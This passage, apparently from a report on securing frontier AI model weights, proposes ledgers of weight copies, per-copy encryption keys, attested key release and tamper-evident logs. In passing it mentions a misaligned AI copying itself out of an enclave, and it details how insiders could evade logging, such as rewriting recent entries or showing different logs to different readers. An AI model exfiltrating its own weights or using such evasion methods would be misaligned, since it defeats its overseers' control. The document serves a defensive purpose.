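A more ambitious proposal is the secure weight module, a tamper-resistant device that stores the weights, runs the model inside and sends out only the answers. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose instructions that an attacker could use to copy data. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) ranked it eighth in importance among possible AI security projects. Banks and internet companies already protect cryptographic keys with hardware security modules, and RAND proposed something similar for weights at SL5.

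*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two other ways of tying weights to hardware. A lab could make a model work properly only on a chip with a particular physical fingerprint, which comes from tiny differences in manufacturing. Or it could build the weights permanently into a chip's circuits.

Keeping weights in sealed modules would help with accounting. If no one can get the weights out of a module, a thief has to take the module itself, and the next inventory will be one short, whereas copying an ordinary file leaves nothing missing. The lab could number its modules and check their seals, much as nuclear inspectors do with containers of plutonium.

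This works only for copies already inside modules. The lab still has to train the model somewhere, load the weights into each module and probably keep a backup. RAND also left open whether modules should be able to pass weights to each other, which would help a lab add capacity quickly. If they could, the number of copies would change without anyone touching a module, and the modules would have to report every transfer.

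The hardware module doesn't exist yet either. Gekker and colleagues cite industry estimates that developing enough protection against physical attacks by states will take 18 months to four years, and they expect a complete module to take several years. They suggest it should slow the model down by less than 10%. Even a perfect module wouldn't stop a rival from training a new model on the protected model's answers, a problem they consider unsolved.

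### Does an output cap make counting unnecessary?

According to Thiergart and colleagues, a tight cap on how fast data can leave an enclave puts a hard limit on theft, even when every other defense fails and nobody notices. The cap would also limit a misaligned AI that tried to copy itself out. Extra copies inside the enclave don't let a thief send data out any faster, so the lab could probably get by with a rough count of them.

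But the cap protects only the copies behind it, not a checkpoint on a forgotten research server, a backup at another company or a drive in transit between two enclaves. RAND warns that thieves can steal weights from an otherwise very secure lab if less secure copies exist. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* lists additional copies among the ways to bypass a security system altogether. To show that it has no additional copies, the lab has to search everywhere the cap doesn't cover and compare what it finds with a list of the copies it meant to make.

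The lab also needs an inventory to set the cap, because the right cap depends on the smallest thing in the enclave that is worth stealing. A limit of 100 GB a year makes the 500 GB version of the trillion-weight model slow to steal, but a 1 GB adapter could get out in less than four days, which would be enough for a thief who already had the base model. A small distilled model would be a bigger problem because it works by itself. RAND concedes that output caps may stop being a workable defense if much smaller models become dangerous.

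RAND appears to set its 5% limit for each enclave separately, so the total amount of data a lab can send out grows with the number of enclaves. If the trillion-weight model were in ten enclaves, together they could send out 1,000 GB a year. An attacker who had broken into all ten could take a different tenth of the 4-bit version from each and have the whole model in six months. To prevent this, the lab would have to divide one total limit among all the enclaves and lower each one's share whenever it added another.

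A cap makes it less important for the lab to keep an exact, up-to-the-minute count of replicas inside an enclave, and more important to find copies outside the enclaves, track the drives that travel between them and know which small models they contain.

### Is the advice workable?

In *"Securing Model Weights" considered pointless*, veteran security engineer Alec Muffett calls RAND's recommendations good security policy but "utterly useless in the real world" for frontier weights. Muffett compares the weights to the source code of Unix, an operating system that belonged to AT&T. AT&T let universities have the code for research under strict legal conditions, which people largely ignored. They copied and shared it for about 20 years, until the free alternative Linux made the secrecy pointless. Muffett expects weights to follow the same path, and notes that people are already running a model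 with 671 billion weights on $1,500 computers.

The comparison with AT&T fits a lab's researchers better than its customers. AT&T had to give universities the whole source code, whereas an AI lab can sell customers a model's answers without giving them the weights. But the lab's researchers, much like the universities, need the weights themselves to do their work, and they may find a way around the rules if these are too inconvenient. This is a good reason to take the problem with debugging and research software seriously.

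Muffett is probably right that any particular model will lose its value, but a lab can allow for this by guarding each model closely only while it is near the frontier. Muffett also argues that companies that share their work openly will eventually win. That may be true, but it concerns whether a lab should keep its weights secret rather than whether it can.

Nevo, who also worked on the 2024 study, responds differently to worries about cost, arguing that the United States should develop the tools for SL5 now but not require labs to use all of them straight away. The tools would then be ready if a model became important enough to need them. Nevo expects full-scale SL5 data centers to cost tens of billions of dollars, and suggests starting with small pilot facilities that run finished models but don't train new ones.

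That first step now looks more realistic. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), organizations could already use proven technology, including devices that let data flow in only one direction, to build SL5 facilities for running models. But these facilities would have fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects rather than general use. They also wouldn't help a lab with its checkpoints and experiments.

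In its work on algorithmic insights, RAND judged that the measures at the lower levels closely match industry practice and that most frontier developers might already be following them. Its experts in 2024 largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. They disagreed most about measures at SL4 and SL5 that would slow down work or change a lab's culture, and about how few people should have access to the weights. SL2 already includes searching for stray copies. Adding a ledger to check those copies against would take some work, but it wouldn't require new chips, new buildings or slower connections.

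## How could a lab build and reconcile a ledger of copies?

Most of the parts for a ledger of weight copies already exist, although nobody seems to have published a design that combines them. Model registries list the versions of each model, and lineage tools record how each file was made. Cloud providers offer inventories of stored files. Key management systems hold cryptographic keys and control who can use them.

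The design below combines these parts. Some steps come from published advice, cited where used. The rest, including how the parts fit together, is a proposal, and there is no public evidence that any lab works this way.

### Registering a copy

Training software should register each checkpoint automatically when saving it, because people forget. *Establish Risks and Controls for the AI Supply Chain, V 1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, advises developers to document where every checkpoint came from, sign the checkpoint cryptographically, and verify the signature before the next stage of training. It also says that different teams typically handle training, fine-tuning and deployment, and that models sit in separate storage between those stages. Informal record-keeping could easily break down at each handover.

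A large checkpoint consists of many files, so the ledger needs one identifier for the whole set. OpenSSF (2025), an open-source security group, describes a signing format that does this with a manifest, a single signed list containing the hash of every file. The hash of that manifest can identify the version. Each copy also needs its own number, since ten copies of one version share a manifest. An entry might look like this, with invented details:

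| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Copy number | C-0412 |
| Version | Manifest hash of the 4-bit build |
| Parent | Final 16-bit weights |
| Location | Storage at serving site 7 |
| Custodian | Operations manager, site 7 |
| Key | K-0412 |
| Expiry date | March 31, renewable |
| Status | Active |

The software that makes a derivative should fill in the parent field. Sharif's draft, submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, includes signed records for quantized versions, but it is one person's proposal and not a standard. The Coalition for Secure AI (2026) recommends that whoever produces a model sign any claims about it. If a parent field turned out to be wrong, the lab could then see which person or program had signed it.

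Expiry dates stop temporary copies from becoming permanent by accident. A research copy might expire after 30 days unless its custodian renews it. When a custodian leaves the company, the entry should pass automatically to their manager.

The software can open a provisional ledger entry when it requests an encryption key for a new copy, then confirm the entry when the finished file has a hash. Creating entries only after the files exist would prevent false entries, but each copy would go unrecorded for a while. Provisional entries don't count as copies. If one is still unconfirmed after an hour, the system looks for leftover pieces of the file and then cancels the entry.

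### One key for each copy

The next step is to encrypt every copy under its own key. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the security company Pattern Labs and Anthropic, sets out principles for running finished models with confidential computing, though it doesn't claim to describe Anthropic's own systems. It advises against protecting too many copies of a model with the same key, because a thief who gets that key can decrypt all of them. Using one key per copy is the strictest form of that advice. The trillion-weight example would need fewer than 1,000 keys, which is a small number for a key management system.

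Encrypting each copy with a separate key also gives each encrypted copy its own hash, which works like the serial number on a secret document. If an encrypted file turns up on the wrong server, the lab can use its hash to identify the registered copy it came from.

Key management systems often use two layers of keys. A data key encrypts the weights, and a master key encrypts the data key. The key service holds the master key, while the encrypted data key can be kept in ordinary storage beside the weights. If 100 copies shared a master key, the lab couldn't cut off access to just one of them without finding every stored version of its data key. Each copy therefore needs its own master key as well as its own data key.

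The lab then has to make sure that only approved machines get the keys. It can do this with remote attestation, in which a machine's hardware produces signed evidence of the software it is running. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* describes the process for a model running on somebody else's computers:

1. The lab encrypts the weights, builds the software that will run them, and gives the key service a list of acceptable software and hardware.
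2. A machine starts that software and asks for the key. A checking program, called the verifier, sends the machine a new random number.
3. The machine's processor and AI chips return signed hashes of their software and settings, tied to the random number.
4. The verifier compares the hashes with the approved values. The random number prevents an attacker from replaying an old answer.
5. If everything matches, the key service sends the key over a secure channel, and the machine decrypts the weights in protected memory.

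NVIDIA's *Required Capabilities* adds that the system must withhold the key if anything fails to match, and must log each key release without recording the key or the weights. The ledger should record each release as an event under the copy's entry, with the time and the machine.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic compare three places to run the key service. A cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the lab's administrator account could change the rules and decrypt the weights. A service on the lab's own machines avoids this but is hard to build securely. RAND's two highest security levels effectively require a service inside the protected hardware, so that keys never leave it. Some of this hardware has no permanent storage, so a service that kept its keys only in memory could lose them in a power cut, leaving the lab unable to decrypt a model it had promised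 to preserve.

### Why are keys easier to count than files?

Encryption keys are easier to track than files. Any program that can read a file can copy it to any folder under any name, but one service creates all the keys and handles every request to use them. Comparing the service's list of keys with the ledger takes seconds. If backup software puts an encrypted file on a server nobody thought of, the file is unreadable until the service releases the key. The lab therefore knows which machines have been able to read the file, even if it doesn't know where the file is.

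Once a machine has decrypted the weights, the release log would look the same whether the machine held them in memory for ten minutes or three months. NVIDIA describes attestation as typically a one-time event at startup, but the lab could make machines repeat it every few hours and report when they shut down. It could then treat a missing report as a discrepancy.

Key counts also miss duplicates of an encrypted file. If someone copies C-0412 ten times without decrypting it, there are eleven files but only one key. Anyone who got that key could open all eleven, so the lab still has to search for files.

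The ledger's most serious gap is that it misses data that leaves after decryption. NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* acknowledges that the design doesn't protect against flaws in the code that runs the model, a compromised key administrator or a physical attack. If an attacker uses such a flaw to send the weights out, the log shows only one ordinary key release to an approved machine. An output-rate limit might still stop the theft.

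Old software creates a related problem. Suppose a lab replaces its model-running program because of a security flaw but forgets to remove the old version from the approved list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could start the old version, get the key legitimately, and exploit the flaw. Approved programs therefore need expiry dates, as copies do.

Attested key release also starts late in a model's life. Pattern Labs and Anthropic cover only running finished models, and they assume that training usually leaves unencrypted weights in the lab's storage. They suggest destroying those weights as soon as the encrypted version is ready. The ledger should list the unencrypted weights as a separate copy that expires within hours.

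### Transfers and searches

Someone has to record each transfer at both ends, as custodians of government cryptographic keys do. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) asks developers to verify a model's signature whenever it moves or changes hands, and to log transfers and changes of ownership. A lab could build on this by having the sending site open a transfer record with a deadline. The receiving site would check the hashes, encrypt its copy under a new key and confirm arrival. The sender's entry would stay open until somebody deleted the original. If no confirmation came by the deadline, a person would have to find out where the data went.

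All of this covers only copies made with approved tools, so the lab also has to search its storage for others. Cloud providers already have software for listing files. AWS's *Cataloging and analyzing your data with S3 Inventory*, a guide to Amazon's cloud storage service, describes daily or weekly lists that can include each file's size, encryption status and older versions. CoreWeave, an AI-focused cloud company, also offers daily and weekly lists.

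AWS's *Discovering your data with S3 Metadata tables* describes a faster option that uses two tables. The inventory table typically reflects changes within an hour. The journal table records new, changed and deleted files in near real time, including which account made the request and which encryption key it used. The journal does not record reads, so it would show someone saving a second copy in the same storage but not downloading the file to a laptop. To detect downloads, the lab needs read logs and the key service's records.

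The search should cover both large files and folders whose contents add up to a large size, because a thousand-shard checkpoint of the trillion-weight model has files averaging only 14 GB each. Weights in a standard format are easy to recognize, and fingerprints can link an unlabeled model to its parent. Neither method works on an unknown encrypted file, so its owner has to explain what it is.

Each tool can miss copies. Amazon's fast tables don't cover directory buckets, a type of storage in the high-speed service S3 Express One Zone. Customers had to list the files in these buckets themselves until April 2026, when the service gained scheduled inventories, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Express One Zone now supports S3 Inventory* (2026). The sizes in the ordinary inventory also leave out unfinished uploads, so a checkpoint that somebody had nearly finished uploading might not stand out.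 No cloud inventory covers laptops, disks inside servers or drives on a shelf, which need their own scanning software or a manual inventory.

### Deletion as an accounting event

Deleting a copy is another event that the ledger needs evidence for. The entry should record who asked for the deletion, who approved it and when it happened. The entry's status then changes to "deletion pending," and it closes only when a later search confirms that the file is gone.

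Storage systems often keep data that users have deleted. With Amazon's versioning feature switched on, an ordinary deletion marks the file as deleted but keeps the older version. An inventory lists old versions only if the lab has chosen that setting. Files that expire automatically can also remain for a while, because the system queues them for later removal. A retention lock prevents deletion until a set date.

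Snapshots preserve deleted files until the snapshots expire. Replication automatically copies files to another location, where the copy may remain after the original is deleted. If replication fails, Amazon's expiry rules don't remove the original until replication succeeds. Deleting a model from backups is slower still, since removing it from an old tape may mean rewriting the whole tape.

Some systems save space through deduplication, which stores identical pieces of data only once, so two files can share the same physical data. Deleting one file then erases none of that data. The ledger should still count both files, since someone could read the model from either. Encrypting each copy under a different key prevents this sharing because the encrypted data no longer matches, but the lab has to pay for the extra space.

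Destroying a copy's key makes most of these leftovers unreadable at once, because the snapshot, the replica and the tape all hold the same encrypted bytes. But the key service must also destroy its own backups of the key, and any copy that someone decrypted earlier stays readable. Someone may also find a way to break the encryption one day, as Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn. The ledger should therefore distinguish "key destroyed" from "erased," and the lab should still delete the encrypted files where it can.

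This convenience is also dangerous, because one mistaken command could make a model permanently unreadable. For its permanent copies, a lab might require two people to approve destroying a key, and it might keep a spare key in a separate place, though it would then have to guard the spare too. SL5 rules out spare keys, so a lab at that level would have to rely on several copies with different keys.

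### A month's reconciliation

Suppose a lab begins the month with the 833 entries from the earlier example. During the month, it creates 140 checkpoints, 12 fine-tuned versions and 40 adapters. A new serving site adds three entries: a 16-bit copy, a 4-bit copy and a group of running replicas. Staff and software delete 120 checkpoints, 8 fine-tuned versions and 25 adapters. All the numbers are invented.

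| | Copies |
|---|---|
| Entries at the start | 833 |
| Created or received | +195 |
| Deleted | −153 |
| Expected at the end | 875 |
| Found by search | 877 |

The totals differ by only two, but matching entries to individual copies reveals more discrepancies. The search finds 868 copies that match entries and nine that are unregistered. Seven entries have no copy at the listed location.

| Discrepancy | Number | What the lab does |
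|---|---|---|
| **Unregistered copies** | **9** | |
| Deleted checkpoints still in snapshots | 3 | Reopens their entries until the snapshots expire |
| Fine-tuned versions that storage software replicated elsewhere | 2 | Registers them and reviews the replication setting |
| Duplicate from a transfer that timed out and restarted | 1 | Records it and deletes it |
| 4-bit version a researcher made for an experiment | 1 | Identifies the parent, then registers and encrypts it |
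| Fine-tuned version in a new folder | 1 | Corrects the location in its existing entry |
| Unencrypted final weights in a temporary folder | 1 | Registers and isolates the copy, then starts a security investigation |
| **False entries** | **7** | |
| Checkpoints an automatic rule deleted without updating the ledger | 5 | Confirms the deletions in the storage journal and closes the entries |
| Old location of the version in the new folder | 1 | Makes the same correction as above |
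| Backup drive missing from a vault | 1 | Destroys the drive's key and keeps looking |

Most of these are ordinary housekeeping. Before acting on any of them, the software should check the file directly, as AWS recommends, because AWS's inventories can omit recently added or deleted files.

The temporary folder is much more worrying. The key log shows that an approved server received the key nine days earlier for a maintenance job, and the engineer in charge confirms that the job saved the weights unencrypted. That explains the copy, but anyone with access to the server could have read it during those nine days. Investigators have to examine the server's access and network logs for that period. If the logs have a gap, the lab can't rule out that somebody took a copy, and it should say so in the record.

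Because the missing drive has its own key, the lab can destroy that key to make the data unreadable without affecting any other copy, assuming nobody has taken the key as well. The entry should stay open and marked "missing," so that an employee can't hide a loss by closing it. Unlike the imaginary disks at Los Alamos, this drive clearly existed, since the ledger has its hash, its key and a signed receipt from the vault.

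After the corrections, the ledger has 877 entries, of which 876 match a copy and one is for the missing drive. If the next month's replicated files are also unregistered, the lab should fix the software that makes them instead of adding entries by hand each time.

### What can "continuous" mean?

A lab could reasonably call its account continuous if approved tools register copies as they make them and the lab frequently searches for the rest. It should state both how long registration takes and how long an unregistered copy could go unfound, because the two delays are very different. Registration can take seconds. With the provisional entries described above, no approved tool could get an encryption key without leaving a record.

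An unregistered copy takes longer to find. It would exist for an average of 12 hours before the next daily search began, or three and a half days before the next weekly one, and the lab would still have to wait for the results. Even Amazon's hourly table might not reveal a stray 4-bit copy of the trillion-weight model before a thief with a one-gigabit connection finished sending it. Searches are mainly useful for finding forgotten copies. To interrupt a theft, the lab needs immediate alerts about large reads, unusual key releases and outgoing data.

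For copies held in memory during reinforcement learning, a lab could record when the training group starts and stops, which machines belong to it, and which version of the weights it started from, then count the running machines every few minutes. Recording every weight update would create a huge log with little value.

### Costs and possible answers

An average large training run saves 2,100 checkpoints. At 1,000 shards each, that creates 2.1 million files, and nearly as many deletions if the lab keeps few checkpoints. Amazon charges a small fee for each change recorded in its journal, and it cut that fee by a third in 2025, according to AWS's *Amazon S3 Metadata now supports existing objects* (2025). The ledger itself would need only one entry per checkpoint, or about one an hour over a three-month run.

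Hashing the data takes more work. At one gigabyte per second, a single machine would need almost four hours to hash a 14-terabyte checkpoint. If the machine that writes each of the 1,000 shards also hashes it at that speed, the machines finish in about 14 seconds. They can also do this in the background after training resumes. Encryption adds more work, but the machines can divide it the same way.

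Researchers may find the system harder to work with than the training team does. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* specifies that protected software should have no interactive login, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic explain that protected environments disable debugging features. These restrictions are reasonable for a finished product, but many research tools need the access they remove. A compromise is to give researchers a capped-output server, as RAND suggests, and search it every hour. The normal command for saving a model could register it automatically, so researchers would need to fill in a form only to keep a copy past its expiry date or move it out.

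Very large models also complicate attested key release because they run on groups of chips. NVIDIA's *Release Notes* for the first general release of its system list support for single H100 and H200 chips, with groups of H100s under a separate arrangement. Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the security of connections between chips out of their design. A lab would have to check that its setup protects the whole group, and some older machines might never qualify. Those machines could still have ledger entries, with a note that their key releases are less trustworthy.

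The lab needs cloud partners' cooperation to account for the copies they hold. It can keep control of the encryption keys and ask for daily file lists, but the partner still runs the hardware and could make backups without mentioning them. Encryption makes those backups less dangerous. The lab also has to trust the chip maker's attestation, which is hard for outsiders to examine because NVIDIA's system is proprietary and lacks public specifications, according to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). A contract could give the lab the right to inspect storage, although a partner that runs a classified network would probably refuse.

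A complete ledger would help thieves, because it would show where every copy is, who looks after it and perhaps which one has the weakest protection. AWS similarly notes that anyone who can read its stored inventory reports can see all the details in them. A lab could store locations separately from hashes and parentage, and show each custodian only the copies at their own site. Auditors could read the full list on a machine inside the lab, with no way to export it. The ledger should identify keys by number and never contain the keys themselves.

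A thief who already has broad access could probably find weights by searching storage directly, so going without a ledger would offer little protection. But the few people who can see the whole ledger would be obvious targets for recruitment or hacking. The lab should log every search these people make and require a second person's approval before anyone downloads the full list.

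## How can the records be protected from alteration?

An administrator who copies a model might also be able to delete the record of the copying, so the next reconciliation would find nothing wrong. A lab can guard against this with a tamper-evident log, a record of events that lets readers detect whether entries were later changed or deleted. The ledger shows the current state of each copy, and the log records the events that led to that state, such as the copy's creation, a key release or the copy's deletion.

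### Write-once storage

The simplest protection is to write the log to a medium that can't be rewritten. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) suggests recordable CDs, write-once disks and paper. It mentions Cliff Stoll, who tracked a hacker in the 1980s and attached a printer to a networked computer for this purpose. A hacker can't alter printed pages over the network, but someone with access to the room can remove them.

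Many products sold as write-once storage use ordinary disks and rely on software to prevent overwriting. An administrator who controls that software or has access to the disks may still be able to change the records. In the slides for *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach make the same objection to write-only appliances, whose security depends on the appliance working correctly.

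A lab can also send every entry to a second machine that other people run. Schneier and Kelsey accept that a fast, reliable connection to a trusted machine would make their method unnecessary. Most labs should probably do this first, but they then have to trust the second machine's administrators. Cryptography lets other people check those administrators' work.

### A hash chain of three entries

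In a hash chain, each entry's hash also covers the hash before it. With H as the hash function and + meaning "joined to," a chain of three entries looks like this:

hash 1 = H(entry 1)

hash 2 = H(hash 1 + entry 2)

hash 3 = H(hash 2 + entry 3)

Suppose someone edits the second entry to blame a different engineer. The hashes in the table are invented and much shorter than real ones, which are usually 32 bytes.

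| Entry | Original text | Original hash | Text after the edit | Hash after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C-0901 created at site 2 | 7a1c | unchanged | 7a1c |
| 2 | Engineer 14 read C-0901 in full | e93b | Engineer 41 read C-0901 in full | 05d8 |
| 3 | C-0901 deleted | 4f60 | unchanged | b72e |

The third hash changes even though nobody touched the third entry. Anyone who wrote down 4f60 before the edit can see that the log now ends in b72e. Deleting the second entry would also change the final hash.

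Someone who edits a record in a hash chain can recalculate the later hashes so that the chain is still valid. The chain therefore can't reveal an administrator's edits if the only copy of its final hash is on the administrator's own machine.

### Protecting entries made before a break-in

Schneier and Kelsey's design makes it much harder to rewrite the chain, even if nobody has recently saved the final hash. It uses a secret key that changes after every entry:

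1. The logging machine and a trusted machine start with the same secret key.
2. For each entry, the logging machine uses the current key to compute a code from the latest hash in the chain. Nobody can produce the right code without the key.
3. The logging machine hashes the key to get the next one, then erases the old key.
4. Later, the trusted machine works out all the keys from the first one and checks every code.

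A hash can't be run backwards, so an intruder who finds the key for entry 501 can't work out the key for entry 500. Cryptographers call this forward security. The intruder can delete old entries but can't forge replacements, and the trusted machine will detect the gap.

Suppose an engineer copies a model at 2 p.m. If the engineer takes over the log server at 3 p.m., they can't secretly change the record of the copying, but if they take it over at 1 p.m., they can leave the copying out of the log. Schneier and Kelsey say that no security measure can protect entries written after a takeover. None of the entries are therefore protected from an administrator who has controlled the server from the start.

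Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that several machines regularly record each other's latest hashes in their own logs. If a lab's serving sites did this, someone rewriting one site's history would have to rewrite the others' too.

### A tree of eight entries

Crosby and Wallach assume that the log's operator may be dishonest from the beginning, so outsiders have to check the log often. This is slow with a chain because a reader has to go through every entry in between. They use a form of Merkle tree instead. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left:

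```
                    root
                 /        \
           H1234            H5678
          /     \          /     \
       H12      H34      H56      H78
      /  \     /  \     /  \     /  \
     H1  H2   H3  H4   H5  H6   H7  H8
```

An inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log. For entry 3, the operator supplies H4, H12 and H5678, and a reader who already has the entry and the root calculates:

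H3 = H(entry 3)

H34 = H(H3 + H4)

H1234 = H(H12 + H34)

root = H(H1234 + H5678)

If the result matches the root, entry 3 is in the log. The reader doesn't need to see the other seven entries. Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a log of about a million entries (2²⁰) needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each.

A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log. Suppose the reader saved the root when there were six entries. The operator now supplies H1234, H56 and H78, and the reader checks two calculations:

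old root = H(H1234 + H56)

new root = H(H1234 + H(H56 + H78))

Both roots are computed using the hashes H1234 and H56, which cover the first six entries, so those entries haven't changed. For a million entries, this proof needs at most 21 hashes.

Crosby and Wallach tested their version on a log of 80 million events. It needed about 3,100 bytes to prove that a randomly chosen event was in the log, whereas a hash chain would need an average of 40 million hashes. One processor core could add 1,750 events per second, or 10,500 if the signing happened elsewhere. A lab with 1,000 replicas that each renewed their keys every four hours would record about 2.2 million key releases a year, which the 2009 prototype could have logged in 21 minutes.

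The proofs are useful only if somebody asks for them. Crosby and Wallach point out that an operator who knows nobody will check a particular root can freely change the entries under it. Checking a random sample of roots is enough to make repeated tampering very risky.

### How websites use these logs

Certificate Transparency is the best-known example of such logs. When a browser connects to a website, the site presents a certificate in which a certification authority vouches for the site's identity. A careless or hacked authority may issue a certificate for a site to someone who doesn't own it. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) describes public logs of certificates built on Merkle trees. Website owners can search these logs for certificates they never requested, though the logs don't prevent bad certificates from being issued.

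Certificate authorities have a strong reason to log their certificates, because browsers can reject any certificate that lacks the signed timestamp a log returns when it accepts one. *Merkle Tree Certificates* (Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) notes that the rules often require timestamps from at least two logs. This draft standard reverses the usual order, so the authority logs the certificate first and the finished certificate contains its own inclusion proof.

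A lab could do the same with the service that holds its encryption keys. The service would release a key only after receiving proof that the request was already in the log. Nobody could then decrypt a registered copy through the service without leaving a record. However, a log failure could prevent the machines that serve the model from starting.

The lab would also need people with a reason to read the log, as website owners have. It could notify custodians of every event involving their copies and ask them to report any they didn't expect. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda warns that such logs are "useless without monitoring." In *Building a Transparent Keyserver*, he adds a log to a public directory of encryption keys, along with a tool for users to check which keys the directory has listed under their email address.

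### Can an operator show different logs to different readers?

A dishonest operator could keep two trees, one that includes an engineer's export of the weights and one that omits it. The operator could then show the complete tree to security staff and the other to an outside auditor. Both would pass every inclusion and consistency check, because each is a valid log by itself. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in Certificate Transparency and say that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

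Readers can catch the operator by comparing roots. They could send each other the roots they receive, or the operator could publish each root somewhere everyone will see it, such as a newspaper. Using witnesses is more convenient. These are outside services that sign a root only after checking that it extends the last root they signed for that log. Readers then reject any root without enough witness signatures. Witnesses are cheap to run because they store only the latest root of each log. In Valsorda's system, they add less than a second of delay.

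Valsorda's directory requires signatures from two of its three witnesses. Any two pairs share at least one witness, so an operator can't get two conflicting roots accepted unless some witness signs both. However, one of the witnesses belongs to Geomys, which runs the directory. If Geomys were dishonest, its witness could sign both roots, and the other two could each honestly sign one. Requiring all three signatures would prevent this, but then the directory couldn't publish anything new whenever a witness was offline.

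If readers accept a log signed by any three of its ten witnesses, two separate groups of three could sign different versions of it. Valsorda therefore says that the people monitoring the log need signatures from at least eight of the ten, since any group of eight shares at least one witness with any group of three.

Witnesses also need to be independent of each other. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* reports that custodians are running 15 purpose-built witness devices but that one team, TrustFabric, backs the whole network, and it recommends adding more independent organizations.

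### Keeping the entries private

An AI lab can't publish a list of where its weights are. *The Checkpointed Local Log (CLL)* (Mih, 2026) proposes keeping the entries private and sending only small signed summaries to outside witnesses. Mih calls these summaries checkpoints, but they are unrelated to training checkpoints. Each summary commits the operator to the log's whole history so far, but reveals only the number of entries and how often the operator sends summaries. The proposal is one person's draft, not an approved standard.

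Mih requires an operator to declare the longest interval between summaries once it starts sending them, so that witnesses can tell when one is missing. If a new summary doesn't extend the last one a witness accepted, the witness must refuse to sign it and treat the failure as evidence of tampering. The operator must also name its witnesses, and it can't count any it runs itself. Valsorda's directory has only two witnesses that count under this rule.

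Entries made since the last witnessed summary have no outside protection. If a lab sends a summary every hour, an administrator has about an hour to rewrite a recent event. The lab could shorten that window by sending a summary every few seconds, or immediately after any full read of the weights.

An auditor may need to see some kinds of events and not others. Crosby and Wallach handle this by attaching labels to the tree. If an entry has the label "export," so does every hash above it, up to the root. The operator can then show the auditor every entry labeled "export" and prove that the hidden branches contain no others. The auditor still has to trust whoever attached the labels, because an export labeled as routine maintenance would stay hidden.

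### Signing model files

The same methods can protect the models themselves, beginning with digital signatures. The lab signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. In the OpenSSF format described earlier, the lab signs a list of hashes, covering every file in the model. This is stronger than storing a hash in the ledger, because someone who swaps the model and edits the ledger still can't produce the lab's signature.

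Signatures are much less useful for counting copies. A stolen copy has the same valid signature as the original, and an old version that the lab meant to retire still has a valid signature too. Mih explains that signing individual records doesn't reveal whether someone has deleted one of them. A log of signatures helps more. If machines refused to load models whose signatures weren't in the log, a thief who used the lab's signing key to approve an altered model would have to log its signature before those machines would load it, and the lab could discover the misuse by reading the log.

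### Recording how a model changed

Nagaraj (2026), in *Telemetry and Concealment in Self-Adapting Generative AI*, proposes a "Merkle Weight Chain" for models that keep learning while in use. Despite its name, it is a hash chain and not a tree. Each link covers the model's new weights, the previous link and a hash of the latest training data:

*h*ₜ = H(*W*ₜ + *h*ₜ₋₁ + H(*B*ₜ))

*W*ₜ stands for the weights after update *t*, *B*ₜ for the data used in that update, and *h*ₜ₋₁ for the previous link.

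Nagaraj tested the chain on a toy model with 24 weights and ten updates. Changing the weights at the third update by 0.01 changed all eight hashes from that point on. Any sound hash chain would do this, and the test doesn't show how long hashing a large model would take. At the hashing speed assumed earlier, 1,000 machines would take about two seconds per update to hash the 16-bit version of the trillion-weight model.

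Checking the chain could be harder than making it. Each link is calculated from the weights themselves, so an auditor needs the full weights from every update to recalculate the chain. If the formula used a hash of the weights instead, the auditor could check the links without the full weights, but could not confirm that each hash matched a real model.

To reduce the work, Nagaraj would add a record only when the model's behavior had changed by more than a set amount. In a simulation of 500 updates, a fast-learning model produced 128 records, a slow-learning one produced 29, and an unchanging one produced none. This suits a regulator who wants to know when a model needs retesting, but it doesn't help a lab count copies, because copying a model doesn't change its behavior.

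Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend regular hash checks of finished models. During training, the weights keep changing, so there is no fixed hash to check against. A thorough record of training might include the weights before and after every update, the optimizer's numbers, the random seeds and the training data. They expect this to require too much storage and call for research into a method that scales.

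A rough calculation supports them. If the trillion-weight model took 100,000 updates to train, saving 14 terabytes each time would require 1.4 million terabytes of storage. A 32-byte hash of each state would take only 3.2 megabytes in total, but nobody can reconstruct a model from its hash. Banerjee and Aarne see promise in making training exactly repeatable. An auditor could then rerun part of the training from a saved checkpoint and check whether the result matched the next one.

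### What a perfect log can miss

A tamper-evident log can prove that nobody has changed or removed the events recorded in it, as long as someone outside the operator's control holds a recent root hash. It can't prove that every copying event was recorded, or that the recording machine's entries were accurate.

In the earlier example, a lab recorded 60 new copies and missed another that an engineer took home. The lab could use the log to prove that the 60 records were unaltered, but the log would contain nothing about the engineer's copy. Witnesses wouldn't reveal the omission, because they check that entries have only been added to the log, not what happened in the data center. Mih also warns that a witnessed log may contain false entries, and that the operator may keep a second log hidden from the witnesses.

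John Kelsey made a similar point about the design he developed with Schneier. He wrote in a mailing-list message, reproduced in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), that such logs work only "if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written." Even Crosby and Wallach's design, which doesn't require trust in the log's operator, requires trust in the programs that send events to the log. If a copying program reports "loaded the model for serving" when it has sent the weights elsewhere, the log will preserve the false report.

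A lab can make it harder to leave events out of the records by keeping several independent logs, each under a different administrator. The storage system would record full reads, the key service would record key releases, and network equipment would record large transfers. A key release with no matching read, or a large transfer with no approved purpose, would need an explanation. Each machine could also add an entry every minute, even when nothing had happened, so that an outage would leave a visible gap. A compromised machine could still send these entries while hiding a copy.

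### What hardware adds

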